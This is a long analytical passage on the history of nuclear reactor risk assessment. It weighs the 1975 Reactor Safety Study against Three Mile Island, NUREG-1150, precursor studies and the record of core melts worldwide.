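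For more than an hour, the main coolant pumps kept a mixture of steam and water moving through the core, which cooled it well enough. When the pumps began to shake badly, the operators shut them off to avoid damaging them. The steam and water then separated, uncovering the top of the core. About two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began, someone suspected the relief valve and closed a second valve behind it. By then the fuel was overheating, and it took several more hours to restore stable cooling.

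About half of the core melted, and some of the molten fuel ran to the bottom of the reactor vessel. The vessel and the containment held. The plant released mostly radioactive gases such as xenon, which disperse quickly and do not build up in the body. Only about 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of tens of millions in the core. Official studies estimated that the radiation would cause at most about one cancer death. Governor Richard Thornburgh announced an advisory evacuation on March 30, according to the history *Three Mile Island* (2019). More than 100,000 people left the area.

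### The ranking that the NRC had neglected

In the Study's terms, a transient had turned into a small loss-of-coolant accident, and human error had then disabled the emergency cooling. The Study had found transients, small loss-of-coolant accidents and human error all to be important. In its estimates for Surry, the smallest pipe breaks and transients followed by a loss of heat removal together accounted for about 70 percent of core melts, and the largest breaks for about 7 percent.

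Regulators had focused on large breaks. The AEC had made the sudden break of a main pipe the standard test of emergency cooling, and had spent much of its research money on it since the late 1960s. Lewis and colleagues had criticized this in September 1978. The NRC told its staff in its January 1979 policy statement to use risk assessment in setting priorities for research and inspection, but this came too late to affect Three Mile Island. The NRC had a better opportunity in the three years after October 1975, but it was promoting the Study's overall result and making little use of its ranking.

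It is hard to know whether different priorities would have prevented the accident. Training operators to recognize a small leak through a relief valve would have been cheap, and there had been a recent warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was at low power and they closed off the valve after about 20 minutes, so no damage followed. Lewis wanted outsiders to examine minor incidents like this one, and a regulator who took the Study's ranking seriously would have had a reason to examine it closely.

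### What the Study had not analyzed

The Study's ranking fitted the accident better than its detailed analysis did. Leaving the feedwater valves closed was a human error that fits easily into a fault tree. It was harder to foresee that operators would turn down emergency cooling that was working because they misunderstood what was happening. The Study's team had mostly counted errors in which people failed to do something or left equipment in the wrong state. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, later concluded that poor training had left the operators unprepared and that their actions had made a minor incident serious. EPRI's adjustment for operators, which included only the good they could do, looks especially doubtful after the accident.

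Three Mile Island also differed from Surry, although both plants had pressurized water reactors. Westinghouse built Surry's reactor, while Babcock & Wilcox designed Three Mile Island's. The Babcock & Wilcox steam generators held much less water and could boil dry within a couple of minutes of losing feedwater. The relief valve at Three Mile Island was set to open before high pressure shut down the reactor, so an ordinary loss of feedwater was enough to open it. At Surry, the reactor would normally have shut down first.

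For example, using invented figures, if a relief valve opens twice a year and sticks open one time in 100, the plant will have a small leak about once in 50 reactor-years. The Study's figure for the smallest pipe breaks at Surry was one in 1,000 reactor-years, 20 times lower. The risk of a melt would rise by less than 20 times, because operators can close off a stuck relief valve but not a broken pipe. Still, an analyst who applied Surry's figures to this plant could have badly underestimated the chance of its most likely serious accident.

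### Vindication or discredit

Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes that the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report", because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk. He adds that the Study's later reputation has made the rise of risk assessment look more inevitable than it was. Fairewinds, an antinuclear group that hosts the Union of Concerned Scientists' review of the Study, sees the accident as a refutation of the Study. The group writes that the government had used the Study as "definitive proof" that reactors were safe, and that a reactor melted down two years after the review.

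There is a good but limited case that the accident vindicated the Study. By the Study's figures for Surry, accidents beginning with a small leak or a transient were by far the most likely kind, while the existing rules reflected a view that they were not the main concern. One accident cannot confirm a ranking, but this one fits the Study's much better than the regulators'. It does not similarly support the Study's overall estimate of one in 20,000, and a partial melt so early in the industry's history is, if anything, evidence against it.

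The critics are right that the summary was too reassuring, though "proof" overstates what the team claimed. In the summary, the "most likely" core melt killed nobody, which was about right for this accident. But its estimate of property damage, under $1 million, left out the reactor itself, and cleaning up the plant eventually cost about $1 billion. Its readers would also not have expected a melt with no immediate deaths to drive more than 100,000 people from their homes.

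Some people thought the accident showed that the Study had been too pessimistic. In *Supplemental view by Thomas H. Pigford*, Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the president's commission, argued that the plant's equipment had "performed better than expected" and that WASH-1400 had suggested far greater core damage and releases. The release supports him, since even the mildest melt in the Study let out 0.002 percent of the iodine, far more than escaped here. The core damage supports him less. He wrote in 1979, and engineers did not learn how much fuel had melted until they lowered cameras into the vessel in the 1980s. Their findings do suggest that the Study was too pessimistic in treating every partial melt as a complete one, because half of this core melted without breaching the vessel. But this is only one case, and the operators restored cooling before the rest of the core could melt.

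The president's commission and a second inquiry, led for the NRC by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, both called for more use of risk assessment. According to the NRC's historian, the method recovered partly because regulators no longer needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could instead use it to find out what was wrong with them.

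## How reactor risk estimates changed after 1979

The NRC and the utilities soon produced the risk assessments that the two inquiries into Three Mile Island had called for. Over the next decade, analysts corrected several of the faults the Lewis Committee listed. They examined earthquakes and fires in more depth, found a more defensible way to estimate common-cause failures, and published whole probability distributions instead of a median with an error factor. They made much less progress on human error. The main result of the decade was NUREG-1150, an NRC analysis of five plants. Two of them, Surry and Peach Bottom, were the plants WASH-1400 had analyzed, so readers could compare the new figures directly with those of 1975.

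### Earthquakes at individual plants

The first large assessments after the accident were of plants near big cities. Zion is 40 miles north of Chicago and Indian Point is 35 miles north of New York, and the NRC's staff suspected that a few such plants accounted for a disproportionate share of the country's reactor risk. The utilities submitted their studies of Zion in September 1981 and Indian Point in March 1982. Vollmer noted in an internal NRC memorandum, *External Events in Probabilistic Risk Assessments (PRA)*, that both studies covered earthquakes, fires, floods and high winds. The GAO, Congress's audit office, consulted experts and the study's reviewers about Indian Point and reported that the utilities' analysts had identified the main contributors to the risk but not its precise level, a finding roughly in line with the Lewis Committee's critique.

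Earthquakes turned out to matter far more than WASH-1400 had estimated. Its figure of one earthquake-induced melt in 10 million reactor-years, give or take a factor of ten, implies a mean of about 0.3 per million. In 1986 NRC staff estimated the mean for Millstone 3, in Connecticut, at 6 per million using the utility's figures for how often the ground would shake, and at 100 per million using another set. The lower estimate is about 20 times WASH-1400's, and the higher one exceeds WASH-1400's total for all internal causes at Surry. These comparisons are between different plants, but the 17-fold gap between the two Millstone estimates comes only from the choice of earthquake data, and it is much wider than an error factor of 5 would suggest.

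### The beta factor

For common-cause failures, analysts replaced the square-root model with methods based on the beta factor, written β. This is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its duplicates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has two pumps, that each fails to start one time in 100 (Q = 0.01), and that β is 0.1. The probability that both fail is:

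βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² = 0.001 + 0.00008 ≈ 0.0011.

If the failures were independent, the probability that both pumps fail would be one in 10,000, about a tenth of the beta-factor estimate. A third pump would reduce the independent estimate to one in a million, but the beta-factor estimate would stay at about one in 1,000 because the shared cause would stop all three.

The Study's upper model for the control rods in effect used a beta factor (β) of 0.01, since it assumed that one rod failure in a hundred had a cause that stopped every rod. Later analysts improved on the Study by keeping that kind of model, estimating β from records of components that had failed together, and dropping the independent model. β remains uncertain because multiple failures are rare. However, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 in the pump example increases the answer by a factor of only 3.5. The choice of curve in the square-root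 model changed the answer by a factor of 500 or more.

### The 1987 draft and the second attempt

Within a year of Three Mile Island, several people had pointed out to the NRC that much less radioactive material had escaped than they would have expected from the Study. The NRC reassessed its release estimates, then decided to recalculate the risk at Surry, Peach Bottom, Zion, Sequoyah in Tennessee and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. Sandia National Laboratories led the work. The first draft, the NRC's *Reactor risk reference document*, came out in February 1987 and did badly in review.

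A panel under William Kastenberg, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, found the draft hard to follow and thought an unreasonably short schedule had led to shortcuts in estimating how often accidents would happen. It also criticized the use of new computer programs that nobody had properly validated, and called the polling of experts "seriously flawed". Other reviewers objected to the charts, which showed ranges without the mean or the median. The NRC's staff had apparently left these out to avoid the Reactor Safety Study's mistake of understating uncertainty, but the reviewers thought the staff had overcorrected and suppressed information that the analysis had produced.

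The NRC redid much of the analysis, issued a second draft in 1989, and in June of that year set up a committee of nine to review it. The chairman, Herbert Kouts, had served on the Lewis Committee. The other members included Rasmussen, Kastenberg, an EPRI executive and specialists from West Germany, Sweden and Britain. The committee considered the draft a major step forward and wanted the NRC to publish it quickly. Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the committee's report to the commissioners (*Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, 1990). The NRC published the final version, *Severe Accident Risks*, in December 1990. It published the comments on both drafts and the staff's answers in a separate volume (Taylor, *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, 1991).

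This review was much better than the one the Reactor Safety Study received. The NRC asked the second group of reviewers, the Kouts committee, whether the staff had dealt with the first group's criticisms, a check nobody made in 1975. But the committee could not repeat the calculations and had not reviewed much of the supporting material on fires.

### Asking experts for distributions

Analysts had little data on what molten fuel does to a containment, so for the second draft they used a formal procedure for collecting expert opinion, called expert elicitation. They assembled seven panels, only one of them on how often a core would be damaged. Specialists in elicitation trained the panel members, who then heard presentations on each question and had several weeks to study it and do their own calculations. The experts gave their estimates in private interviews, as probability distributions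 instead of single values, and had to write down their reasons. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. They then drew thousands of combinations of values from these and the other distributions and calculated the result for each.

Averaging the experts' estimates with equal weights is the belief-weighted average that the Lewis Committee had accepted, with each expert's view treated as an equally credible model. A single absurdly low estimate can no longer pull the answer down by orders of magnitude, as it could in the square-root method, but a single very high one can pull it up.

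Mean estimates of earthquake hazard depended heavily on which experts took part. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked five seismic scientists to weight eight models of how shaking weakens with distance. Four gave one model a weight of zero. The fifth, who had devised it, gave it a weight of 1 and the other seven zero, so its average weight was 20 percent. The Kouts committee identified this weight as the dominant reason Livermore's estimates of the earthquake hazard were consistently higher and more uncertain than EPRI's. The two sets of medians were reasonably close, but the means were far apart. The fifth expert might have been right, and a large disagreement among experts is itself useful information.

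The same problem affected the most important question about Peach Bottom, whether molten fuel would reach the containment's steel shell and burn through it. Accidents with this kind of failure accounted for about 90 percent of the deaths calculated for the plant. Nearly every panel member thought the shell would either almost always or almost never fail. On a panel of five, replacing one member who held the second view with one who held the first would raise the average probability of failure by about 0.2. Careful interviewing cannot remove this dependence on the choice of experts, so the committee asked for research to settle the question. It was also uneasy that the analysts had asked experts about leaks from the main coolant pump seals, which an experiment could have measured.

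Such wide distributions made the old argument about means and medians more important. Some of the means in NUREG-1150 were higher than the 95th percentile, which happens for a lognormal curve only when the error factor exceeds about 220. The Kouts committee thought the mean was better for safety decisions, because it gives more weight to pessimistic estimates, and that the median was closer to what most engineers believed. It supported reporting both the mean and the median along with the whole distribution, which answered the Lewis Committee's complaint about how the Study had presented its results.

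### Surry and Peach Bottom, 1975 and 1989

The Kouts committee compared the second draft of NUREG-1150, published in 1989, with the Reactor Safety Study. The Study had given medians and mostly covered accidents that start inside the plant, so the committee also used medians for such accidents from the 1989 draft. NUREG-1150 counts core damage, a slightly wider category than the core melts counted in the Study.

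| | Surry, 1975 | Surry, 1989 | Peach Bottom, 1975 | Peach Bottom, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median frequency per million reactor-years | 60 | 23 | 29 | 1.9 |
| 95th percentile divided by the median | 5.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Containment stays intact | 0% | 81% | 0% | 26% |
| Containment fails early, or the release bypasses it | 24% | 13% | 100% | 57% |

The median fell by a factor of 2.6 at Surry and 15 at Peach Bottom. With the Study's method of giving Surry twice the weight, the average falls from 50 per million reactor-years to 16, or about one in 63,000. The owners had changed both plants since 1975, so this drop does not show that the Study overestimated the risk of the 1975 reactors by a factor of three. Surry's two units could now share emergency pumps and water supplies. At Peach Bottom, operators could vent the containment to remove heat, and the owner had made changes to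 deal with failures to shut down. Failures to remove heat and failures to shut down had contributed 96 percent of the plant's total in 1975. New calculations also showed that if the reactor failed to shut down, it would produce less power than Rasmussen's team had assumed, which gave operators more time.

The analysts also added an accident that the Study had left out. If the seals on Surry's main coolant pumps fail, the reactor loses water as it would through a small broken pipe. Including seal failures raised the estimated frequency of small losses of coolant tenfold. A rough calculation multiplies the Study's 20 melts per million from the smallest breaks by ten to get 200, which would have raised Surry's 1975 total from about 60 to about 240. The Lewis Committee had called any omission that doubled the risk significant, so the members who had a "nagging uncertainty" about missed accidents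 were right in this case. Improvements to the plant more than offset the increase.

The seals mattered even more at Zion, where the second draft put the mean frequency of core damage at 340 per million reactor-years, or about one in 3,000. A loss of cooling water followed by a seal leak accounted for 85 percent of this. The utility agreed to install better seals, make the cooling water more reliable and improve its procedures, which the analysts thought would reduce the figure to about 50 per million. Taylor told the commissioners that the final version would reflect these changes. Both the original figure and the easy remedy support the committee's view that the method is best used to find such weaknesses. They also show the risk of extrapolating from two plants to 100.

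The ranking of accident types also changed. In 1975, losses of coolant and accidents that bypass the containment made up 72 percent of Surry's estimated core melt frequency. In 1989 they made up 23 percent, and transients, mostly involving a loss of all alternating current, made up the rest. The owner's improvements explain some of this change, so it is not a fair test of the Lewis Committee's trust in rankings, but a regulator could not have relied on the 1975 ranking for long. The share from accidents that bypass the containment, such as the check-valve failure, did not change. They were 8 percent of the total in both analyses and dominated the danger to the public in both.

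Estimates of the radioactivity released fell the most. At a frequency of once in 100,000 reactor-years, the Study put the release from Surry at a third of the core's iodine, while the 1989 figure was less than a hundredth of 1 percent. The estimated frequency of core damage was lower, and new test data suggested that the containment would hold 130 pounds per square inch instead of 80. Researchers had also learned that iodine, which Rasmussen's team had treated as an insoluble vapor, combines with cesium into a compound that dissolves in water, so much more of it would stay in the building.

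The ratio of the 95th percentile to the median hardly changed. The Lewis Committee had been certain that a factor of 5 was too small, yet a far more careful analysis later arrived at 5.6 and 6.8. This supports the Study less than it seems to, because fifteen years of extra data had probably narrowed the range while the inclusion of neglected uncertainties widened it. The ratio also covers only internal causes and the uncertainties that the analysts varied. Different groups of analysts often disagreed by much more than a factor of 5, which is better evidence of how wide the band should be.

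### Human error and other gaps

When a boiling water reactor fails to shut down, operators have a few minutes to inject a neutron-absorbing liquid. Rasmussen's team had settled on a 10 percent chance that they would fail to do so. For NUREG-1150, one group of analysts put the probability at 2 percent for Peach Bottom, and another, using a different method, put it at 0.01 percent for Grand Gulf. Grand Gulf's operators had to fetch keys first, and only two operators would be available at the start instead of three, so if anything their chance of failure should have been higher. The Kouts committee could find no major difference in the control rooms to explain the 200-fold gap, and the difference in method probably accounts for most of it. In a European exercise, several teams had estimated error rates for the same tasks and disagreed so much that the organizers called human reliability analysis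 "an art rather than a science".

The analysts also mostly left out errors of commission, in which operators misunderstand the situation and do something harmful, as they did at Three Mile Island. The Kouts committee thought such errors might add as much to the risk as some of the mechanical failures that analysts studied closely. The committee also considered the quality of a plant's management important, but nobody knew how to include it in the estimates.

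Other gaps matched those on the Lewis Committee's list. The analysts carried uncertainty through to the release of radioactivity but not into the calculation of deaths. They covered earthquakes and fires at only two of the five plants. They left out sabotage, ruptures of the reactor vessel and accidents that start while a reactor is shut down. The treatment of common-cause failures was better than in 1975, but it did not cover electrical control circuits. The committee also wanted firmer support for the probability that all of a plant's batteries would fail together, which was critical to the results.

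### Risk-informed regulation

In the 1980s the NRC adopted safety goals that define an acceptable risk. According to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), the average person near a plant should have a risk of immediate death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents, and a risk of fatal cancer from the plant no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. About two Americans in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so the second goal allows two deaths per million people per year.

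The NRC's safety goals rest on the same kind of comparison as the Study's executive summary, but they count cancers separately and use the comparison as a limit, not as evidence that reactors are safe. They measure only the health of people nearby, so a plant could meet them even if an accident would make a large area uninhabitable. The Kouts committee pointed out that many European countries set goals for that outcome. It also noticed that when a plant's calculated figure met the NRC's goals, people tended to accept it, although the NRC had not intended the goals to decide whether a particular plant was safe.

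In 1988 the NRC told every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to use a risk assessment for this. The NRC endorsed wider use of the method in a policy statement in 1995. In 1998 it published Regulatory Guide 1.174, on how owners can use risk assessments to justify changes to their plants. In *WASH-1400*, Bartel (2016) describes the resulting system as combining calculated probabilities with engineering judgment. The NRC calls this "risk-informed" regulation, as distinct from "risk-based" regulation, in which decisions would depend on the calculated probabilities alone.

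Under the guide, an owner who wants to test a pump less often, for example, calculates how much this would raise the frequency of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million per reactor-year counts as very small. The owner must also show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection, and must monitor the effects of the change. The guide separates uncertainty about data and models, which analysts can try to estimate, from uncertainty about completeness, and warns that the size of an omitted risk is "difficult (if not impossible)" to estimate. The NRC sensibly requires margins and layers of protection to deal with accidents that nobody has calculated, but this works only if regulators do not use a low calculated risk as a reason to reduce the margins.

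New rules may give risk assessment more weight. In October 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, an optional licensing framework for new reactors in which risk assessment would help determine which accidents a design must withstand. Part 53 would depend more on the assessment being complete than the 1998 guide does, because the guide applies to plants that already comply with older rules. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026.

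### The Union of Concerned Scientists' objections

David Lochbaum, the group's nuclear safety engineer, argued in 2000 that the plant owners' assessments were too flawed for the NRC to use in relaxing tests and inspections. His best evidence was a comparison of near-identical plants. Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas share one standard design, but the owners' analysts disagreed by a factor of 10 on the chance of core damage from a flood in the same electrical room, and by a factor of 20 on the chance from a small loss of coolant. These coolant accidents ranked fifth among the causes of core damage at Callaway and eighteenth at Wolf Creek. The NRC had no formal standard for the assessments and had not defined core damage. Lochbaum also cited Indian Point, where the calculated frequency of core damage was 27 percent higher for one reactor than for its neighbor, but that difference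 is well inside any reasonable error band.

He also objected that the assessments assumed flawless designs, although the NRC had recorded 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. Ashok Thadani, the NRC's director of research, conceded in January 1999 that this was "a recognized weakness". Thadani argued that a design error is a blunder and not a random event, since a plant either has one or does not, and so analysts could not treat it as a probability. But a pump's true failure rate is also fixed, and analysts express their uncertainty about it as a distribution. They could have done the same for undiscovered design errors, starting from the 3,540 known cases.

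Lochbaum's comparison of human errors is weaker. He cited an Idaho laboratory's study of 20 operating incidents, in which human performance contributed over 90 percent of the importance on average, compared with 5 to 8 percent of the risk in the assessments. Incidents chosen for study because something went wrong are likely to involve more human error than the typical accident sequence. But the gap is so large that selection may not explain all of it, and the Kouts committee had independently called this part of the method one of its weakest.

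The plant owners could reply that their assessments had led to improvements. The Kouts committee listed more reliable feedwater systems, better protection against flooding and stronger pump seals. These changes are useful even if the total risk estimate is wrong, so they are evidence that the method has value, but they do not show that its numbers are certain enough to justify fewer tests.

Lochbaum's last complaint was that most owners calculated the probability of core damage but not the harm to the public. The NRC began a new study of that harm in 2007, concentrating on Surry and Peach Bottom. According to World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences*, the NRC wrote in a draft report that the accidents it had analyzed would cause "essentially zero immediate deaths". It put the risk of a fatal cancer from such an accident at millions of times lower than the general risk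 of dying of cancer. Like the 1975 comparisons, this one compares a calculated risk with one based on recorded deaths, and it covers only the accidents the analysts chose to study.

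## The 1975 estimate against the record of reactor accidents

Commercial reactors have now run long enough for a rough test of the Study's figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 there was almost nothing to test it against. Lewis and colleagues noted that several hundred reactor-years without a melt gave at best an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is r melts per reactor-year, the chance of no melts in T reactor-years is exp(−rT), which falls to 5 percent when rT is about 3. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, so the 95 percent upper limit was:

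3 ÷ 300 = 0.01, or one melt in 100 reactor-years.

The limit is 200 times the Study's figure of one in 20,000, so the record could neither confirm nor refute that figure. Lowering the limit to one in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years of operation for 100 reactors.

### Learning from near misses

The Lewis Committee had suggested that the NRC learn more from the same experience by using the Study's methods to analyze events that might have been the early stages of a serious accident. The NRC gave this work to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1979.

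Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 plant owners' reports of failures and other incidents from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail and classed 169 as precursors. A precursor had to disable at least one function that a plant needs in an accident, degrade more than one, or be an unusual event that could start an accident, such as a total loss of grid power.

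They then calculated the chance that each precursor would have ended in severe core damage. If something had actually started an accident, they used the failure probabilities of the systems that had to respond, allowing for any that were already broken. If workers had found a safety system broken when nothing else was wrong, they estimated how many accidents might have started while it was out of action. In May 1974, for example, three auxiliary feedwater pumps at Turkey Point 3, in Florida, failed to start in a test. Suppose, with invented figures, that pumps like these had been out of action for two weeks, that the plant lost its main feedwater three times a year, and that the operators would fail to cool the core another way one time in ten. The chance of core damage would be:

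3 × 2/52 × 1/10 ≈ 0.012, or about one in 90.

Minarick and Kukielka called 52 of the precursors significant because each had at least about a one in 1,000 chance of leading to severe core damage. About 38 percent of the 52 involved human error. Minarick and Kukielka used the probabilities to estimate a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. This rate is 34 to 90 times the Study's figure.

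The accident at Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco, in California, contributed heavily to the estimate. At Rancho Seco, the operators lost many of their instruments and the steam generators dried out. Three Mile Island alone contributed about half, because core damage had occurred there and so had a probability of 1.

The individual parts of the calculation were much closer to the Study's than the total was, with many of the frequencies and failure probabilities within a factor of 10 of its medians. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue 1983), a memorandum by the NRC's director of research, attributed the larger gap in the total mainly to common-cause failures and subtle interactions that risk assessments could not yet model. The Lewis Committee had named common-cause failures as a weakness of the Study.

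The precursor estimate was very uncertain. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center that produced it, wrote in the preface that it could be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 or 100. If it was 100 times too high, the rate would be between one in 59,000 and one in 22,000, as low as the Study's. He asked whether anyone in early 1979 could have said if an accident like Three Mile Island was likely every 4 years or every 100. Minogue considered the best-known result, the core-damage frequency, the least reliable because it required the most extrapolation from actual events. The failure rate for auxiliary feedwater systems, for instance, came from eight events.

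### The industry's recalculation

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities had set up after Three Mile Island, reviewed the precursor study in 1982 and concluded that its estimate was 30 times too high. Dividing the Oak Ridge range by 30 gives 6 to 15 cases per 100,000 reactor-years, one to three times the Reactor Safety Study's 1975 figure.

Some of INPO's reasons, as Minogue reports them, were good. INPO found that the event trees were too general to reflect the equipment at particular plants, that some of the precursors were not relevant, and that Oak Ridge had given operators too little credit for improvising. Others are harder to accept. INPO counted reactor-years into 1982 but added no precursors from after 1979, which lowers the rate no matter how many occurred in those years. Oak Ridge's draft for 1980 and 1981 listed 56 events that could count as significant,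 eight of them with a chance of core damage above one in 1,000.

INPO also assumed that the repairs made after Three Mile Island and other serious events would work. That assumption is reasonable for estimating the risk in 1982 but wrong for checking the Study, which described plants as they were in 1975.

The industry and the NRC disagreed most about the worst events. Lochbaum found in 2017 that the industry's estimates for the ten most serious precursors averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's. That average includes Three Mile Island, on which both sides had to agree. If the industry's figure for that accident equaled the NRC's, the other nine averaged only about 2 percent. For the Browns Ferry fire, the industry's estimate was less than 1 percent of the NRC's. Since no probability can exceed 1, the industry must have put the chance of a melt in that fire below one in 100, consistent with the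 Study's disputed one in 300.

Lochbaum also examined ten serious safety violations since 2000, for which the industry's estimates averaged 12.7 percent of the NRC's. He concluded that the gap had barely narrowed and that such calculations prove nothing, but in his own figures, excluding Three Mile Island, the gap shrank from about fiftyfold to about eightfold. He also chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which would favor cases where the NRC's estimate was high. Even so, a typical eightfold disagreement about events that both sides had studied closely is hard to reconcile with an error factor of 5.

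After the reviews, Oak Ridge lowered its range slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Minogue compared this with the average of the risk assessments that plant owners and others had published by then, about 3 per 10,000 reactor-years. He thought the two were consistent if one left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, on the assumption that the industry had fixed the problems behind them.

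This assumption covers only repeats of those three accidents, not kinds of accident that nobody has analyzed. Minogue himself gave the example of Rancho Seco, where the reactor had cooled too quickly, which can crack a reactor vessel that is still under pressure. He wrote that this was arguably a new class of accident that earlier risk assessments had not treated. The Study had judged vessel bursts too rare to matter.

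### The count through 2025

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the world's total operating experience at 20,551 reactor-years in January 2026. At the Study's rate, that should have produced about one core melt.

Rose and Sweeting, in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted 3,731 American reactor-years to the end of 2011, when 104 reactors were running. Since 2013, according to NucNet, 12 have closed, and three have started up since 2016. Beyond Nuclear's *Operating U.S. commercial power reactors* lists 94 operating, all of them light-water reactors like Surry and Peach Bottom. Adding fourteen years with just under 100 reactors gives an estimated American total of roughly 5,100 reactor-years. The Study's rate predicts about a quarter of a core melt in that time. There has been one, at Three Mile Island, where half of the core melted. It counts because the Study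 treated any partial melt as complete.

The table gives the probability of at least as many melts as the record contains. The first probability assumes a rate of exactly one in 20,000. The second assumes that all reactors share a single unknown rate, which follows a lognormal distribution with the Study's error factor of 5.

| Accidents counted | Number | Chance at exactly 1 in 20,000 | Chance with the error factor of 5 |
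|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Three Mile Island | 1 | 22% | 28% |
| World: Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 27% | 37% |
| The same, plus Chernobyl | 3 | 9% | 22% |
| The same, plus Dumfries, Scotland, 1967 | 4 | 2% | 13% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three separate units at Fukushima | 5 | 0.4% | 9% |
| The four accidents in the fourth row, plus Monroe, Michigan, 1966, and Lucens, Switzerland, 1969 | 6 | 0.07% | 6% |

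The American record of one melt in 5,100 reactor-years is compatible with the Study's figure, but also with many others. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 900 to one in 200,000 per reactor-year. The best single estimate is one in 5,100, which is about four times the Study's rate and just inside the top of the Study's stated range.

The result also depends on when the count stops. Stopping just after an accident overstates the rate, and stopping just before one understates it. By early 1979, American plants had run for about 440 reactor-years, and at the Study's rate the chance of a melt in that time was about 2 percent. A calculation done that April, just after the Three Mile Island accident, would have made the Study look badly wrong.

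WASH-1400 advised against applying its results for more than five to ten years, or to more than 100 plants. By its estimate, the chance of a core melt in 1,000 reactor-years, the most those limits allow, was about 5 percent, or 22 percent at the top of its range. The melt at Three Mile Island came in the fourth year. This is mild evidence that the estimate was too low, and it is probably the fairest test, because the study set its limits before anyone knew the outcome.

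The worldwide count of core melts looks worse for the Study, but much of it comes from reactors that the team never claimed to describe. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with graphite in the core and no Western-style containment. Excluding it is legitimate if the reactor-years of similar reactors are also excluded, which would slightly lower the expected number of melts.

Fukushima is closer to the Study's subject. The three reactors that melted in 2011 were boiling water reactors from the same General Electric family as Peach Bottom. The cause was a tsunami, a hazard that depends on the site, and American sites differ. The Poisson formula behind the table also assumes that melts are independent. These three came from one wave, so the 0.4 percent in the fifth row overstates the evidence against the Study. Counting the accident once is also a problem, because the Study's unit is one reactor for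 one year and three reactors melted. For people living near a six-reactor site, a rate per reactor is little help in judging the chance of several melting together.

Rose and Sweeting excluded the early reactors at Monroe and Lucens as experimental, and doubted that the core at Lucens had melted at all. But the IAEA's database lists both among the world's power reactors, so a count that leaves out their accidents should also leave out their operating time. Both ran so briefly that this hardly changes the total, but whether their accidents are counted matters a good deal because the expected number of accidents is only one.

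### Estimates after Fukushima

Fukushima led several groups to estimate accident rates directly from the record. Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts in power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years to the end of 2011:

4 ÷ 14,766 ≈ 0.00027, or one in about 3,700 reactor-years.

Their 95 percent interval ran from one melt in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548, which excludes the Study's one in 20,000. With 443 reactors in the world, they expected about three more melts in 25 years, with a range of 0.8 to 7.7. There have been none since 2011. Repeating their calculation with the IAEA's newer total gives one melt in about 5,100 reactor-years, with an interval from one in 2,000 to one in 18,900. This interval still narrowly excludes the Study's figure, but it would not if the Dumfries accident were left out.

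*How safe is nuclear power* (2016) also examined whether operators had learned from experience. Four accidents are too few to show a trend, so the study included minor ones from a list in the Guardian newspaper and a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. The Guardian list showed no clear improvement after about the first 500 reactor-years. In the broader data, the yearly chance of an incident or accident fell from 1 percent per reactor in 1963 to 0.4 percent in 2010. The paper concluded that there had been little or no learning, and that this supported the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that reactors cannot operate without major accidents.

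The data do not fully support that conclusion. A fall of more than half is a substantial improvement, and minor incidents may not follow the same trend as melts. The lists also depend on what people reported. Sovacool's list includes 54 events at American reactors, where the rate elsewhere would have predicted about 15, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether the United States had more accidents or better records. The IAEA makes its members' reports of such events public for only 12 months. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* describes the same obstacle.

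Some other counts are much less careful. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes a claim that technical failings alone have melted a core once in every 2,461 reactor-years, more than eight times the theoretical rate, which is evidently the Study's. The claim starts from 23 accidents and attributes 17 to human error. The remaining six imply about 14,770 reactor-years, which is the operating time of power reactors. Rose and Sweeting found only four melts in those reactors, so the 23 probably include accidents at research or military reactors, whose operating time was left out. The claim also wrongly lowers the rate by excluding human error, which the Study's figure included.

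Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of disasters and dragon kings*, focused more on the severity of accidents than on the frequency of core melts. They built a data set twice the size of the best earlier one and measured severity by official rating, radiation released and cost. The largest events were far larger than the pattern of the smaller ones would predict. The paper calls these "dragon kings", extreme events with distinct origins. According to Slashdot's *There's A 50% Chance of Another Chernobyl Before 2050, Say Safety Specialists*, the team put the cost of Fukushima at $166 billion, 60 percent of the cost of all other nuclear accidents combined, and estimated a 50 percent chance of another event at least as large within 50 years.

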